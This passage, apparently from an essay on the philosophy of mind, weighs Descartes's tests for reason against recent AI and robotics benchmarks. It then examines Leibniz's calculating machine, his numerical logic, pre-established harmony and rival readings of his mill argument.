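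General language models, by contrast, use one network for many kinds of task. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams thought the fifth version was astonishingly good. The same network also writes programs and formats legal documents. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports a ranking in which language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every system designed only to control robots.

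If each action needed its own arrangement of parts, the specialised systems should have won. Their defeat is evidence against Descartes's premise, though not conclusive, because a large network might contain thousands of narrow mechanisms built during training, and its ranking would not reveal them.

### From a failure to a lack of reason

A robot's failure, like that of Newman's reasoning clock, is evidence that it lacks reason only if its body allowed it to succeed. That condition excuses some failures. Researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to make the movements. *Robot-Use Agents* identifies the long delay between commands as another handicap. A person who saw a plate slipping but couldn't tighten their grip for several seconds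 would also drop it.

Errors in visual perception can look like errors in understanding. In early 2026 a commenter on Leiter Reports wrote that models drew a good possum but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter attributed this to the models' lack of experience of the world. Another reader replied that developers had often trained the visual components separately and attached them afterwards, which left the models able to caption a picture but not to perceive its details.

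However, the robot's body does not explain every failure. People who demonstrate tasks by remote control use the robot's own hands, and they complete the key and peanut butter tasks. The fairest check on the humanoid trial would be to have ordinary people operate the same simulated robot, through the same camera and with the same delays. If they loaded the dishwasher easily, that would show the models caused the failure.

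People also fail when they have the right body and the right training. METR's skilled testers failed some of their attempts, and METR left those attempts out when it calculated task lengths. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for them, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. People do worse still outside their own trades. A careful driver from Lyon, for example, may look the wrong way before crossing a street in London. If any failure proved a lack of reason, nobody would have reason. Descartes needs failures that even the dullest adult would avoid, which is how Erion reads the test. By that standard, a model's inability to design a useful evaluation proves nothing, because most people couldn't do it either, so the dishwasher is a better example for Descartes.

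A general ability can also be unreliable. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish only 37 per cent of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the final results might think the second agent had an ability that the first lacked. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, attribute its growth mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes.

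Unreliability does not explain all the failures, though. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and the model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. If it had an even chance at every task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. So the model could do some of these tasks and lacked something it needed for others. A human engineer might show the same pattern, since she would fail every time at a task that required a programming language she had never learned.

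For the action test, the way an agent fails matters more than how often it fails. The wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow seems mindless because she repeats the inspection after it has stopped being useful. Another commenter on Leiter Reports distinguishes a skill from a "dumb habit" by whether the agent does one thing in order to achieve another. An agent with such an aim has a reason to try another way when the first fails. AI agents that notice a mistake and change their approach, as the better ones now often do, lack the rigidity that Descartes expected. An agent that never noticed its mistakes would fit his description much better, even if it rarely made any.

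### "All the occurrences of life"

In Veitch's translation, Descartes denies that a machine could act "in all the occurrences of life" as our reason enables us to act. If we take "all" strictly, no finite being would pass the test, since nobody knows enough to act well in every situation. Wheeler distinguishes a weaker sense, in which the machine only needs to cope with about as wide a range of situations as people do.

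Even this standard is far more demanding than METR's, which requires success only half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails in fewer than one ordinary situation in a hundred, an observer would need to see about 300 successes in a row. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

The choice of situations matters as much as their number. Someone other than the builder would have to choose them, preferably from the lives of ordinary adults, without letting the agent prepare for each one separately. They would include a blocked sink, a quarrel between neighbours and a train cancelled on the way to a funeral. Many would depend on what had happened weeks before, whereas METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained. Ordinary adults would face the same situations with the same equipment, so that nobody expected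 more of the machine than of them.

Such a record would give moral certainty at most, but that is enough to answer Descartes, who claimed only a moral impossibility. No current system has such a record. Today's language models fail the test if it includes household work, since they rarely succeed in putting a dish in a rack. If it includes only what people do at a computer, the better models pass much of it, and a fair judge would have to look hard for situations that a dull adult could handle and they could not.

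### A difference in kind or in degree

The argument that machines differ from us in kind rests on which tasks they fail. A beginner at chess has the same sort of ability as a master but less of it, so positions that trouble the master will usually trouble the beginner too. Machines are not like beginners in this respect, because they can fail at tasks we find easy and succeed at ones we find hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes.

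Their abilities also seem to follow their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A defender of Descartes could say that a model can do only what its training equips it to do, as a clock can do only what its wheels allow.

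However, people's abilities also depend on their history. Our ancestors handled objects for millions of years, but long multiplication is very recent, and we find laundry easier than arithmetic. Human ability seems evenly spread to us partly because we judge difficulty by what we can do. Fithian also found that for tasks that take people less than two minutes or more than 30, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the time people need, which suggests that much of what makes a task hard is the same for people and AI.

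The gaps are also closing, and failures that disappear within months are poor evidence of a permanent boundary between machines and reason. Playground reports that on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Newsroom America reports that on METR's evaluation-design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. The designer of the household tasks told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple hands.

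On balance, the evidence favours a difference in degree, at least in what the systems can do. But rapid progress made one task at a time would not refute Descartes, since he never denied that a machine could have a special arrangement for any particular job. It would count more against him if a model that had learned to load dishwashers also got better at folding shirts without any training on shirts. If every new chore still needed its own training, Descartes would have been right about how machines work, even if one machine could eventually do every chore.

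## What Leibniz thought machines could do

Leibniz denied that any machine perceives, but he would not have expected to identify a machine by its failure at some task. He spent more than forty years trying to get a calculating machine to work, and he hoped to turn much of human reasoning into calculation. He also believed that every word a person speaks has a complete mechanical cause.

### The calculating machine

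The French mathematician Blaise Pascal designed an adding machine in 1642, when he was nineteen. Leibniz wanted one that could also multiply and divide. In a manuscript of 1685, which the website My Time Machines prints in English, he says he got the idea when he saw an instrument that counted a walker's steps. He thought it "unworthy of excellent men to lose hours like slaves" over sums that anyone could do with a machine.

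A multiplying machine has to add the same number repeatedly without anyone entering it again. Leibniz's solution was the stepped drum, which *Computing Before Computers* (Aspray, Bromley and colleagues, 1990) describes. The drum is a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths, and a small gear slides along a shaft beside it. The gear meets all nine teeth at one end of the drum and none at the other. If the operator slides the gear to 6, each full turn of the drum moves the gear by six teeth and adds 6 to a numbered wheel. The machine has eight drums, one for each digit, and a single crank turns them all.

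The drums sit on a carriage that slides sideways, so they can act on different wheels. In 1685, Leibniz used the example of multiplying 365 by 124 to explain another version of the machine. To do the same multiplication on this version, the operator follows these steps.

1. She sets three of the gears to 3, 6 and 5.
2. She turns the crank four times. Each turn adds 365, and the result windows show 1,460.
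3. She moves the carriage one place to the left, so that the 5 now acts on the tens wheel. Two turns add 7,300, which makes 8,760.
4. She moves the carriage again and turns the crank once. This adds 36,500, and the windows show 45,260.

The machine can multiply by 124 with seven turns of the crank instead of 124 additions, and it stores no products. With eight digits on the drums and a four-digit multiplier, it could in principle carry out a trillion different multiplications. Descartes assumed that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. If each multiplication counts as an action, the machine is a counterexample within arithmetic, because it performs them all with the same eight drums and carriage.

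In a French description of his calculating machine, quoted in *Reinventing machines* (Morar, 2014), Leibniz wrote that even brass had been able to imitate an operation of reason. He admitted that this was only one particular operation, but said that it was among the hardest and that the Pythagoreans had thought the use of numbers distinguished humans from beasts. He hoped the machine would persuade people who could not see how God might put a more general appearance of mind into animals' bodies, which have so many organs.

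Carrying was the machine's weak point. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a lever pushes the next wheel on by one. But if that wheel already shows 9, the push takes it to 0 and creates a second carry, which the mechanism cannot pass on in the same turn. Suppose the windows show 0999 and the operator adds 1. The units and tens go to 0, leaving 0900. A corner of a five-sided disk sticks up through the cover, which shows that a carry is incomplete. The operator pushes it down, which takes the hundreds to 0, and then has to push another disk to get 1000.

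Leibniz demonstrated a wooden model to the Royal Society on 1 February 1673. It did not work properly, and he promised a better one. Robert Hooke, the Society's leading experimenter, examined it from all sides and wanted to take it apart. According to My Time Machines, Hooke publicly attacked it a few days later as a needless tangle of wheels, springs and screws, and said he was making one with a tenth of the parts. The Society still elected Leibniz a member that April.

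Leibniz reported several times that the machine was finished, but Strickland and Lewis (2022), in *Leibniz on Binary*, doubt that it ever worked reliably. In 1714 he was still complaining that Germany lacked people with the skill and industry to carry out a good design. An engineer who tried to repair the one surviving machine in the 1890s failed, and concluded that it had probably never worked. Later engineers have built working copies, using modern techniques and making a few changes to the design.

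### Numbers for concepts

Leibniz thought calculation could deal with much more than quantities. From his youth he planned a universal characteristic, a written language in which the sign for each concept would show the simpler concepts that make it up. A reasoning calculus would supply rules for working with the signs. Two philosophers who disagreed could then calculate which of them was right.

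In April 1679 he tried using numbers as the signs. Each simple concept gets its own number, and a compound concept gets the product of the numbers of its parts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then human, which Leibniz defined as rational animal, is 6. A statement of the form "Every A is B" is true if A's number is divisible by B's.

- "Every human is an animal" is true, because 6 divided by 2 is 3, with no remainder. The 3 stands for what is left of the concept, namely rational.
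- "Every animal is rational" is false, because 2 does not divide exactly by 3.

The scheme also lets people check simple inferences by arithmetic, without thinking about what the terms mean. If Greek is 30, then every Greek is human, because 30 is divisible by 6. Every Greek is also an animal, because any number divisible by 6 is divisible by 2.

The scheme failed for negative statements, because division can show that one concept does not contain another but not whether the two exclude each other. If human is 6, stone is 35 (the product of lifeless, 5, and hard, 7) and musician is 11, then neither 35 nor 11 divides exactly by 6, or 6 by either of them. Yet no human is a stone, while some humans are musicians.

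Leibniz fixed this within the same month by giving each concept two numbers, a positive one for what it contains and a negative one for what it excludes. Human might be +6 −5, because a human cannot be lifeless, and stone +35 −2, because a stone cannot be an animal. "No A is B" is true if the positive number of either concept shares a factor with the negative number of the other. Here 6 and 2 share the factor 2, so no human is a stone. If musician is +11 −1, it shares no such factor with human, so the two concepts are compatible. In the twentieth century, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed that this version gives the right results for the traditional syllogisms.

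One remaining difficulty was that multiplication ignores order, so "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus" would have the same factors. Another was that someone would have to analyse every concept into its simplest parts before assigning the true numbers. Leibniz once estimated that a few well-chosen people could do this work in five years. No one ever completed it, and it is not clear that most concepts have simplest parts.

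### Bodies that act as if there were no souls

The calculating machine imitates one operation of reason, but Leibniz thought the human body performs all of them mechanically, at least as far as anyone can observe. This follows from his doctrine of pre-established harmony, which he defended against Pierre Bayle. Jonathan Bennett has put their debate into modernised English as *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2017).

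Leibniz compares soul and body to two clocks that always show the same time. The clocks could agree because their pendulums are connected, because someone keeps adjusting them, or because each was made so well that they stay together without help. On the usual view, soul and body act on each other. The occasionalists, who included many followers of Descartes, thought that God keeps them in agreement. Leibniz thought that God made them so well at the start that neither needs adjusting. On his view, when a stick hits a dog that is eating, the dog's pain arises from the earlier states of its soul, at the exact moment the blow lands on its body.

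In section 81 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz says that bodies act as if there were no souls, and souls as if there were no bodies, although each seems to influence the other. A French paper of 1702, *De l’ame et du corps (zu Bayle)*, likewise says that mechanical laws can always explain how a body passes from one impression to the next.

Leibniz had a reason from physics for thinking this. As he understood Descartes, the soul cannot add motion to the body but can redirect motion already there, as the keeper of the royal fountains redirects their water. Leibniz replied that the total direction of motion in matter also stays the same. If a soul made some animal spirits swerve left, other matter would have to swerve right to compensate, and nothing would make it do so.

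### The machine that walks about a town

Bayle found the harmony incredible. He compared it to a ship that sails for years with nobody steering, avoids every rock, and reaches harbour whenever it needs to. If Leibniz was right, Bayle wrote, Julius Caesar's body would have gone to the Senate and spoken the same words even if God had destroyed his soul the day after creating it. Leibniz answered in his private notes that there was nothing strange about that. He argued that a good enough craftsman could make an automaton that did a servant's work for years, and that Caesar's body differed from such a machine only in degree.

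In his August 1702 reply to Bayle, Leibniz wrote that a man could certainly make a machine that walked about a town for a while and turned at certain street corners. A more powerful but still finite mind could foresee and avoid more obstacles. If the world consisted of a finite number of atoms, such a mind could calculate everything that would happen in a given period and could construct "a body that could simulate a man". Leibniz did not believe in atoms, and he said that his own theory did not depend on this example. But he thought that the artificial man was as possible as the walking machine.

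Descartes could have accepted much of this, since he had said only that it was morally impossible for a machine to act as reason makes us act. He and Leibniz disagree about ordinary people. Descartes thought Caesar's speech needed a soul because the disposition of his organs could not produce it, whereas Leibniz thought the organs produce speech every time anyone talks, while the soul has corresponding thoughts. Leibniz therefore could not accept Descartes's limit on machine behaviour, or treat apt speech as evidence of something besides mechanism. He told Bayle that nothing on the outside of a man could refute the materialists.

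However, Descartes asked for more than the walking machine can do. It turns at the right corners because its builder knew where they would be, and if the town closed a street, it would walk into the barrier. A mechanical Caesar built on the same plan would give the right speech because its maker had foreseen the debate, and it would give the same speech to an empty chamber. Such a machine needs only the replies that people will in fact call for, whereas Descartes's machine has to be ready for whatever anyone might say, which is why he thought it would not have enough organs.

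Another of Leibniz's examples is closer to the language test. He describes an opera singer sight-reading from a book of scores. The singer's eyes follow the notes and guide his tongue and throat without help from the soul. Given a different score, he would sing something else. Leibniz is therefore committed to the view that bodies can respond flexibly to what they meet, but he does not say what mechanism makes this possible. He relies on God's skill and on the idea that natural machines, unlike those people build, contain smaller machines without end. Descartes could reply that Leibniz promises an explanation without giving one, although Descartes had made similar promises about animals.

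Abstract thought seemed an especially hard case because it is not obvious what in the body could correspond to it. Leibniz answered that even the most abstract reasoning comes with letters or other symbols in the imagination, and that something in the body corresponds exactly to these symbols. Bennett gives the example of a mathematician thinking about the square root of −1. Nothing in her brain could resemble that number, but its written symbol is a physical mark that a mechanism can respond to.

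### Blind thought

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), Leibniz described a kind of thinking he called blind or symbolic. When we think about a polygon with a thousand equal sides, he said, we do not keep in mind what a side, equality and a thousand are. We use the words in place of the ideas, and remember that we could explain them if we had to. He said that we think this way in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

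If people can reach correct conclusions this way, the conclusions depend on how they handle the signs. A machine that handles the signs by the same rules will reach the same conclusions, even though it has no ideas. So it seems Leibniz can consistently hold that machines could reason, in the sense of working out what follows, but do not perceive.

But a person who thinks blindly still perceives something. She sees or imagines the signs, and she remembers that they have meanings. Blind thought therefore does not show that anything could think without perceiving. It does show that a calculation can be correct whether or not anyone attends to what it is about. That is enough to support Leibniz's view of machines, provided he says that a machine carries out reasoning rather than that it thinks.

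Someone might answer that understanding makes a practical difference, because blind thought can go wrong. Leibniz's example is the fastest possible motion, which sounds like a coherent idea. A person can discover that it contradicts itself by thinking about a wheel turning with that motion. If one of the spokes were extended beyond the rim, its end would move faster than the rim.

In principle, a machine could catch such mistakes as well. In the paired-number scheme, a concept contradicts itself if its two numbers share a factor. A lifeless human would be +30 −5, and division is enough to show that both numbers are divisible by 5. Somebody has to choose the numbers first, and this does seem to require understanding the concepts. But according to the pre-established harmony, the hand that writes "animal is 2" also moves by mechanical causes alone. Leibniz can therefore say that the writer's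 soul understands what she is writing, but he can't say that this understanding causes her hand to move.

Leibniz's position is consistent, but it leaves perception with no effect on what a body does, so behaviour cannot show that a body has a soul. He knows that he perceives because he is conscious of himself, and he holds that reason requires each of us to grant the same to other people. This principle is sensible enough for human beings, but it gives little guidance about a talking machine, which would behave like us but have a different nature. In *De l’ame et du corps* he admits that we cannot always tell which masses of matter have souls, and says he could not decide whether the sun, the earth or a diamond has one.

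The view also complicates his account of what makes human minds special. Leibniz thought that animals merely expect what has followed in the past, as a dog fears a stick that has hurt it, while people can also prove necessary truths. But a machine that applied the reasoning calculus would also produce proofs. To keep people above machines, he had to distinguish between producing a proof and knowing that its conclusion must be true. He could not simply say that people are aware of their calculations and machines are not, because he thought that souls also calculate without being aware of it. In his private notes on Bayle, he wrote that when we enjoy a harmony in music, the soul is counting the beats of the vibrations without noticing.

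### Leibniz as a forerunner of artificial intelligence

In 1948, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener chose Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics, the field Wiener founded to study control and communication in animals and machines. The Public Domain Image Archive's *Leibniz's Calculating Machine* introduces an essay by Jonathan Gray that links Leibniz's early visions of computation to today's algorithms and AI. My Time Machines ranks Leibniz and Babbage as the two greatest figures in the history of computing.

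There is a good case that Leibniz anticipated machine reasoning. He proposed to represent knowledge in signs and to reason by applying fixed rules to them, as many AI programs of the twentieth century did. In March 1679 he sketched a machine for binary numbers, in which marbles fell through holes that were open for a 1 and closed for a 0. But he did not anticipate machine minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if his mill argument succeeds, nobody will ever build a computer that truly thinks or perceives.

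Leibniz may have anticipated later inventions without influencing them. Morar argues that his calculating machine's reputation as the ancestor of later calculators dates from 1879, when workmen found the machine in a university attic in Göttingen. German writers then used it to defend Leibniz's priority over Thomas de Colmar, a Frenchman who had sold calculators with stepped drums since the 1820s. Aspray and colleagues say that Thomas had not known of Leibniz's work. Many of Leibniz's papers on logic were not published until 1903, long after George Boole developed his own algebra of logic.

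Dreyfus criticised the programme itself, placing Leibniz in a tradition from Plato to modern AI that treats all intelligent conduct as the application of rules. He thought that much everyday skill does not work that way. The programme also has a mathematical limit, because Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of modern logic, whether it is valid. A machine can still check a given proof, but Leibniz's two philosophers could not settle every dispute by calculation, even if they agreed about all the signs.

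Large language models owe little to the characteristic, since nobody gives them a list of concepts analysed into simple parts. They are closer to the automaton Leibniz described to Bayle. Everything such a model writes has a complete mechanical cause, although that cause is too complicated for the model's builders to follow from beginning to end.

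## Leibniz's mill: the passages and the rival readings

Leibniz thought that a machine could in principle walk about a town or replace Julius Caesar in the Senate, but he denied that it could perceive anything. He used the example of a mill to argue this point at least five times between 1702 and 1714. In the best-known version, a paragraph of the *Monadology*, he does not say why perception cannot be explained mechanically. Interpreters have looked for the reason in the other versions, but they disagree about what it is.

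### Five passages and their opponents

In 1702 Leibniz was arguing with John Toland, an Irish freethinker. Bayle had claimed in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* that bodies cannot feel. He reasoned that a body that loses one colour takes on another, but a body that loses feeling gets nothing similar in its place, so feeling cannot be a passing state of a body as colour is. Toland wrote to Bayle that such arguments failed. As Leibniz understood him, Toland held that matter can become able to think just as it can become round, and that thought stops when the body's organisation breaks down.

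Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* examines Leibniz's answer in a letter to Bayle. Leibniz wrote that even if we could see the smallest parts of a body, we would no more find the origin of perception there than in a watch, or in a mill, where we can walk among the wheels. He wrote that a finer machine differs from a mill only in degree. He added that the image in a mirror comes as close to thought as anything visible, yet the mirror does not perceive, however accurate the image is. The version with the fullest discussion of the mill may be a draft that Leibniz cut before sending, so Bayle may never have read it.

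In the same year Sophie Charlotte, the Queen of Prussia, passed Leibniz a letter in which Toland said that the self is only the result of the impressions things make on the brain. Toland offered to explain what does the thinking if someone could first explain how the earth produces a mushroom. Leibniz replied in a draft that the smallest plant is a hundred million times harder to understand than the soul. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, draws attention to another remark in this draft. Leibniz wrote that whatever traces, machines or motions we suppose in the brain, we will never find there the source of perception or of reflection on oneself, "which is a truly internal action", any more than we could in a watch or a mill.

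Leibniz next argued against Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modernised English in 2005. In the preface, Leibniz says that a thing that senses or thinks is not mechanical like a watch or a mill. He adds that we cannot conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce thought in a mass that had none before.

Leibniz argues against Descartes's followers in a short Latin piece, probably from 1710, known as "On the Souls of Men and Beasts" and translated by Donald Rutherford as *Reflections on the Souls of Beasts* (2014). He agrees with them that no machine perceives, but draws the opposite conclusion about animals. Since animals seem to have everything that we use for sensing, they probably perceive, and so they cannot be mere machines. He says that no perceiving principle arises in a mill or a clock, whether its parts are solid or fluid.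 That would also rule out the animal spirits that ran through the nerves of Descartes's man-machine as a source of perception.

In section 17 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive. If it were enlarged in the same proportions, we could walk into it as we walk into a mill. Inside we would see only parts pushing one another, and "never find anything to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that we should look for perception in the simple substance, and not in the composite or the machine.

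### The argument they share

Lodge extracts a common argument from these passages. With its assumptions written out, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can explain perception mechanically, by the sizes, shapes and motions of parts.
2. Whatever naturally belongs to a thing must be explicable from that thing's nature.
3. The nature of a machine supplies only sizes, shapes and motions.
4. So perception does not naturally belong to any machine.

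Leibniz applies the first premise to perception and whatever depends on it in the *Monadology*, but only to sense and thought in the preface to the *New Essays*. He thought that sensing and thinking depend on perceiving, so an argument that excludes perception from machines also excludes sense and thought. An argument about thought alone, however, might leave a machine with perceptions of a lower kind.

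Leibniz held the second premise for most of his life. In 1669 he told his former teacher Jakob Thomasius that we must not credit bodies with any property "the cause of which cannot be derived from their essence". A ball of wax can be round because wax is extended, and being round is one way of being extended. In the *New Essays* he mocks philosophers who invent a special faculty for everything they want to explain, as though a watch told the time by a "horological faculty" and didn't need wheels. Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, calls this premise the "Mode-Nature View" and describes it as Cartesian, so Descartes's followers could hardly object to it.

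The mill argument has only a negative conclusion. As Lodge points out, it does not prove that simple substances perceive. Leibniz can tell readers of the *Monadology* to look for perception in simple substances because he has already argued that they exist and considers no other candidate.

### What the enlarged machine adds

A visitor to a real mill can see how it makes flour. The wind turns the sails, the sails turn a shaft, the shaft turns a stone, and the stone crushes the grain. These steps fully explain where the flour comes from. Leibniz asks the visitor to the thinking machine to look for an equally good explanation of a perception, using the same sorts of parts and motions. According to Lodge, the mill reminds readers how few resources a mechanical explanation has, without adding a premise to the argument.

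By enlarging the machine, Leibniz also answers a materialist who might say that we would understand perception if the brain's parts were large enough to see. He enlarges the machine in the *Monadology*, and in the letter to Bayle he supposes instead that our eyes are sharper. In the Latin piece on souls he explains why the two are equivalent. If our senses were finer, a machine with tiny parts would look to us as a coarse one does now. Like Boyle, he assumes that small bodies act in the same way as large ones.

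Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland took Leibniz to argue that the visitor sees no mental states in the machine. Lodge dismisses this reading in a footnote because neither of them gives any basis for it in the text. Leibniz's wording also counts against it, since he says that the visitor finds nothing to *explain* a perception. A visitor to a real mill does not see a power of grinding either, but can work out from the wheels and stones that the mill will grind.

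### Locke's thinking matter

The second premise covers only what belongs to a thing naturally, and Locke had suggested that matter might get the power to think from God instead. In his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*, he wrote that we cannot discover by examining our own ideas whether God has given "some systems of matter fitly disposed, a power to perceive and think", or has joined an immaterial substance to them. Commentators call the first possibility superaddition, because God would be adding to matter a power that its nature does not supply.

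Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, attacked Locke's suggestion that God could give matter the power to think. Locke replied that God adds motion to some pieces of matter, growth to plants, and sense to animals, and that people accept all this but object when someone proposes that God could add thought as well. They say that we cannot conceive how matter could think. Locke answered that God's power is not limited to what we can conceive, which he had learned from Newton's work on gravity. He was defending only the possibility of thinking matter, and he told Stillingfleet that the thinking substance in us is very probably immaterial.

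Locke also wrote that we can no more conceive of unthinking matter producing a thinking being than of nothing producing matter. So he seems to have accepted most of what the mill argument could establish, and Leibniz needed a further argument against superaddition, which he gives in the *New Essays*.

1. If a piece of matter thinks, then either it does so naturally, or God makes it think by a miracle, or God has joined to it a substance that thinks by nature.
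2. Matter does not think naturally. (This is what the mill is for.)
3. God does not use miracles to run the ordinary course of nature.
4. So where we find thought, God has joined matter to a substance that thinks by nature.

To support the third premise, Leibniz distinguishes God's power from nature's. God's power is not limited to what creatures can conceive. But everything in the natural order could be conceived by some creature that knew enough, because a wise God would not attach qualities to things for no reason. A power of thinking that had no connection with the nature of matter would be a permanent miracle.

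Leibniz thought the question mattered for religion. In his view, only a miracle could destroy souls that think by nature and have no parts, but if God has added thought to a perishable body, we need a miracle to survive death. Locke was content to rely on God's promise of immortality, while Leibniz wanted people to be able to accept it without revelation.

Leibniz's answer depends on a confident view of how God governs the world, and Locke was much less confident about such things. Leibniz also concedes that God *could* put thought into matter by a miracle. In the *New Essays*, therefore, a thinking machine is impossible in the natural order but not metaphysically impossible.

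### Bare inexplicability

On the simplest reading, Leibniz had no further ground for his first premise. John Searle read section 17 of the *Monadology* this way, and Duncan defends the same reading of that section and of the preface to the *New Essays*. On this view, Leibniz expects readers to think about the mill and their own perceiving and agree that the one could not explain the other, but he does not say what about perception rules out a mechanical explanation.

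1. However closely we inspect sizes, shapes and motions, we cannot conceive how they could combine to produce perception.
2. If they produced it naturally, someone who knew enough could conceive how.
3. Our failure is not due to ignorance.
4. So they do not produce it naturally.

The *New Essays* support this reading well. Leibniz argues there from what "one cannot conceive" to what is not natural to matter, a few lines after arguing the same way against Newtonian gravity. His concession about miracles also supports it, because if he were relying on a definition of perception that excludes machines, a perceiving machine would be a contradiction, and not even God could make one.

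The third step is the weak point. Leibniz accepts that we must not deny things merely because we do not understand them, and claims a right to deny only what is absolutely unintelligible. But as Duncan observes, he gives no general method for telling what we do not understand from what is absolutely unintelligible. He gives examples of successful explanations, such as explaining a body's shape as a limit of its extension, but someone who can recognise a good explanation may still be unable to tell that none will ever be found.

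Lodge thinks Leibniz must have had something more in mind. In another reply to Bayle, written in 1702, Leibniz wrote that we do not prove a thing impossible just by saying we cannot conceive of it. The objector also has to show where the thing conflicts with reason. If Leibniz applied this rule to himself, he needed a positive account of what perception is and why machinery excludes it.

Duncan replies that Leibniz rejected some arguments of this kind but not all of them. Leibniz called one of Descartes's arguments for the immaterial soul a flimsy sophism, but he was objecting to Descartes's step from doubting that the soul is a body to denying it. Leibniz also discussed an argument, which he attributed to Thomas Hobbes, that there are no immaterial minds because we cannot conceive of them. He answered that we can conceive of them. He did not object to the step from "inconceivable" to "nonexistent",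 which would have been an easy reply if he had thought the step was bad.

### The unity of consciousness

In an essay first published in 1974, Margaret Wilson proposed that what Leibniz found inexplicable was the unity of a conscious mind. Her example is someone who sees green and smells cabbage at the same time.

1. The sight and the smell belong to one consciousness.
2. A machine always consists of separate parts.
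3. No description of separate parts explains how a sight and a smell could belong to one consciousness.
4. So no machine can explain conscious perception.

Suppose that one wheel in the enlarged machine responds to the green and another to the cabbage. The visitor can inspect both wheels, and the rod that connects them, without finding anything that has the whole experience. (Kant later discussed an argument of this type.)

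Lodge says he knows of no positive evidence that Leibniz was concerned with this kind of unity, but this overstates the lack of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* quotes two passages that come close to such evidence. In the *New System* (1695), Leibniz says the soul gives us a true unity, corresponding to "what is called the *I* in us", which could not occur in an artificial machine. In 1702 he told Bayle that our consciousness of this *I* refutes the materialists. However, neither passage mentions the mill, and Wilson herself relies heavily on a letter written almost thirty years before the *Monadology*. She admits that Leibniz is "extremely inexplicit" in section 17.

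A more serious difficulty is that most perception, as Leibniz defines it, is not conscious. He says in the *Monadology* that no perception can be explained mechanically, but an argument from the unity of consciousness would show at most that a machine cannot be conscious. The machine might still perceive as a person does in a dreamless sleep.

Blank (2010), in *On Interpreting Leibniz's Mill*, tries to close this gap by reading the mill passages alongside Leibniz's other writings, especially his early ones. In those writings Leibniz calls two things connected if neither can exist without the other, and says that connected things form a genuine unity. The parts of a body are not connected in this sense. If a miller takes a cog out of a wheel, both the cog and the wheel still exist. But on Blank's interpretation, nobody can be aware of a thought without being aware of herself as thinking it,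 or aware of herself without being aware of some thought. Leibniz therefore thought that anyone could discover that minds are unities by paying attention to their own thinking, and was not simply stipulating it.

This would explain why Leibniz tells a story about visiting a machine when he could have deduced his conclusion from a definition. The story brings out what readers already believe about matter and thought. Blank also points out that in the letter to Bayle, Leibniz says a machine could produce the most beautiful things but never *s'apperçoive* of them. English translators write "perceive", but the French verb ordinarily means "notice", and Leibniz took his word "apperception" from it.

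Even so, the argument applies to unconscious perception only indirectly. Blank suggests that if conscious states cannot belong to a machine, the idea that other mental states do is not very plausible. A materialist could reasonably reply that unconscious states are exactly the ones a machine might have. Much of the evidence also comes from the 1670s, and Leibniz may have expected less of his readers by 1714.

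### The unity of perception

In 1998 Lodge and Marc Bobro proposed a reading that does not appeal to consciousness. They used the passage three sections before the mill where Leibniz defines perception as a state that represents a multitude in a unity, or simple substance.

1. A perception is a state in which something without parts represents many things.
2. Every machine has parts.
3. So no state of a machine is a perception.

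This explains the mirror in the letter to Bayle. Leibniz says that one thing expresses another when they have a constant and regular relation, as a map has to a city. A mirror expresses the room in front of it, and a trace in the brain might express the room equally well. But the left half of the mirror reflects the door and the right half reflects the window, and nothing in the mirror represents both without having parts of its own. Leibniz compares trying to solve this with better glass to folding a surface, which never produces a solid body, however many the folds, because a surface has no thickness to add up.

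A few lines later he defines perception as "the expression of a multitude in a unity". Lodge and Duncan both take this definition to be the reason behind the example of the mirror, and this reading fits the letter best. Leibniz then says that thought is an action of a thing on itself, but he introduces this as an additional point, with the words "We can also see".

But it is hopeless as an argument against Toland, who thought that brains perceive and so had no reason to accept a definition on which only things without parts can perceive. Duncan's solution is that Leibniz was both explaining why he himself thought Toland was wrong and trying to persuade people who did not share his philosophy. Leibniz's explanation goes as follows.

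1. Perception is expression by something simple.
2. So a machine cannot perceive.
3. So we could not explain perception by a machine alone.
4. We should not explain it by a machine and a miracle.
5. So we should reject mechanical materialism.

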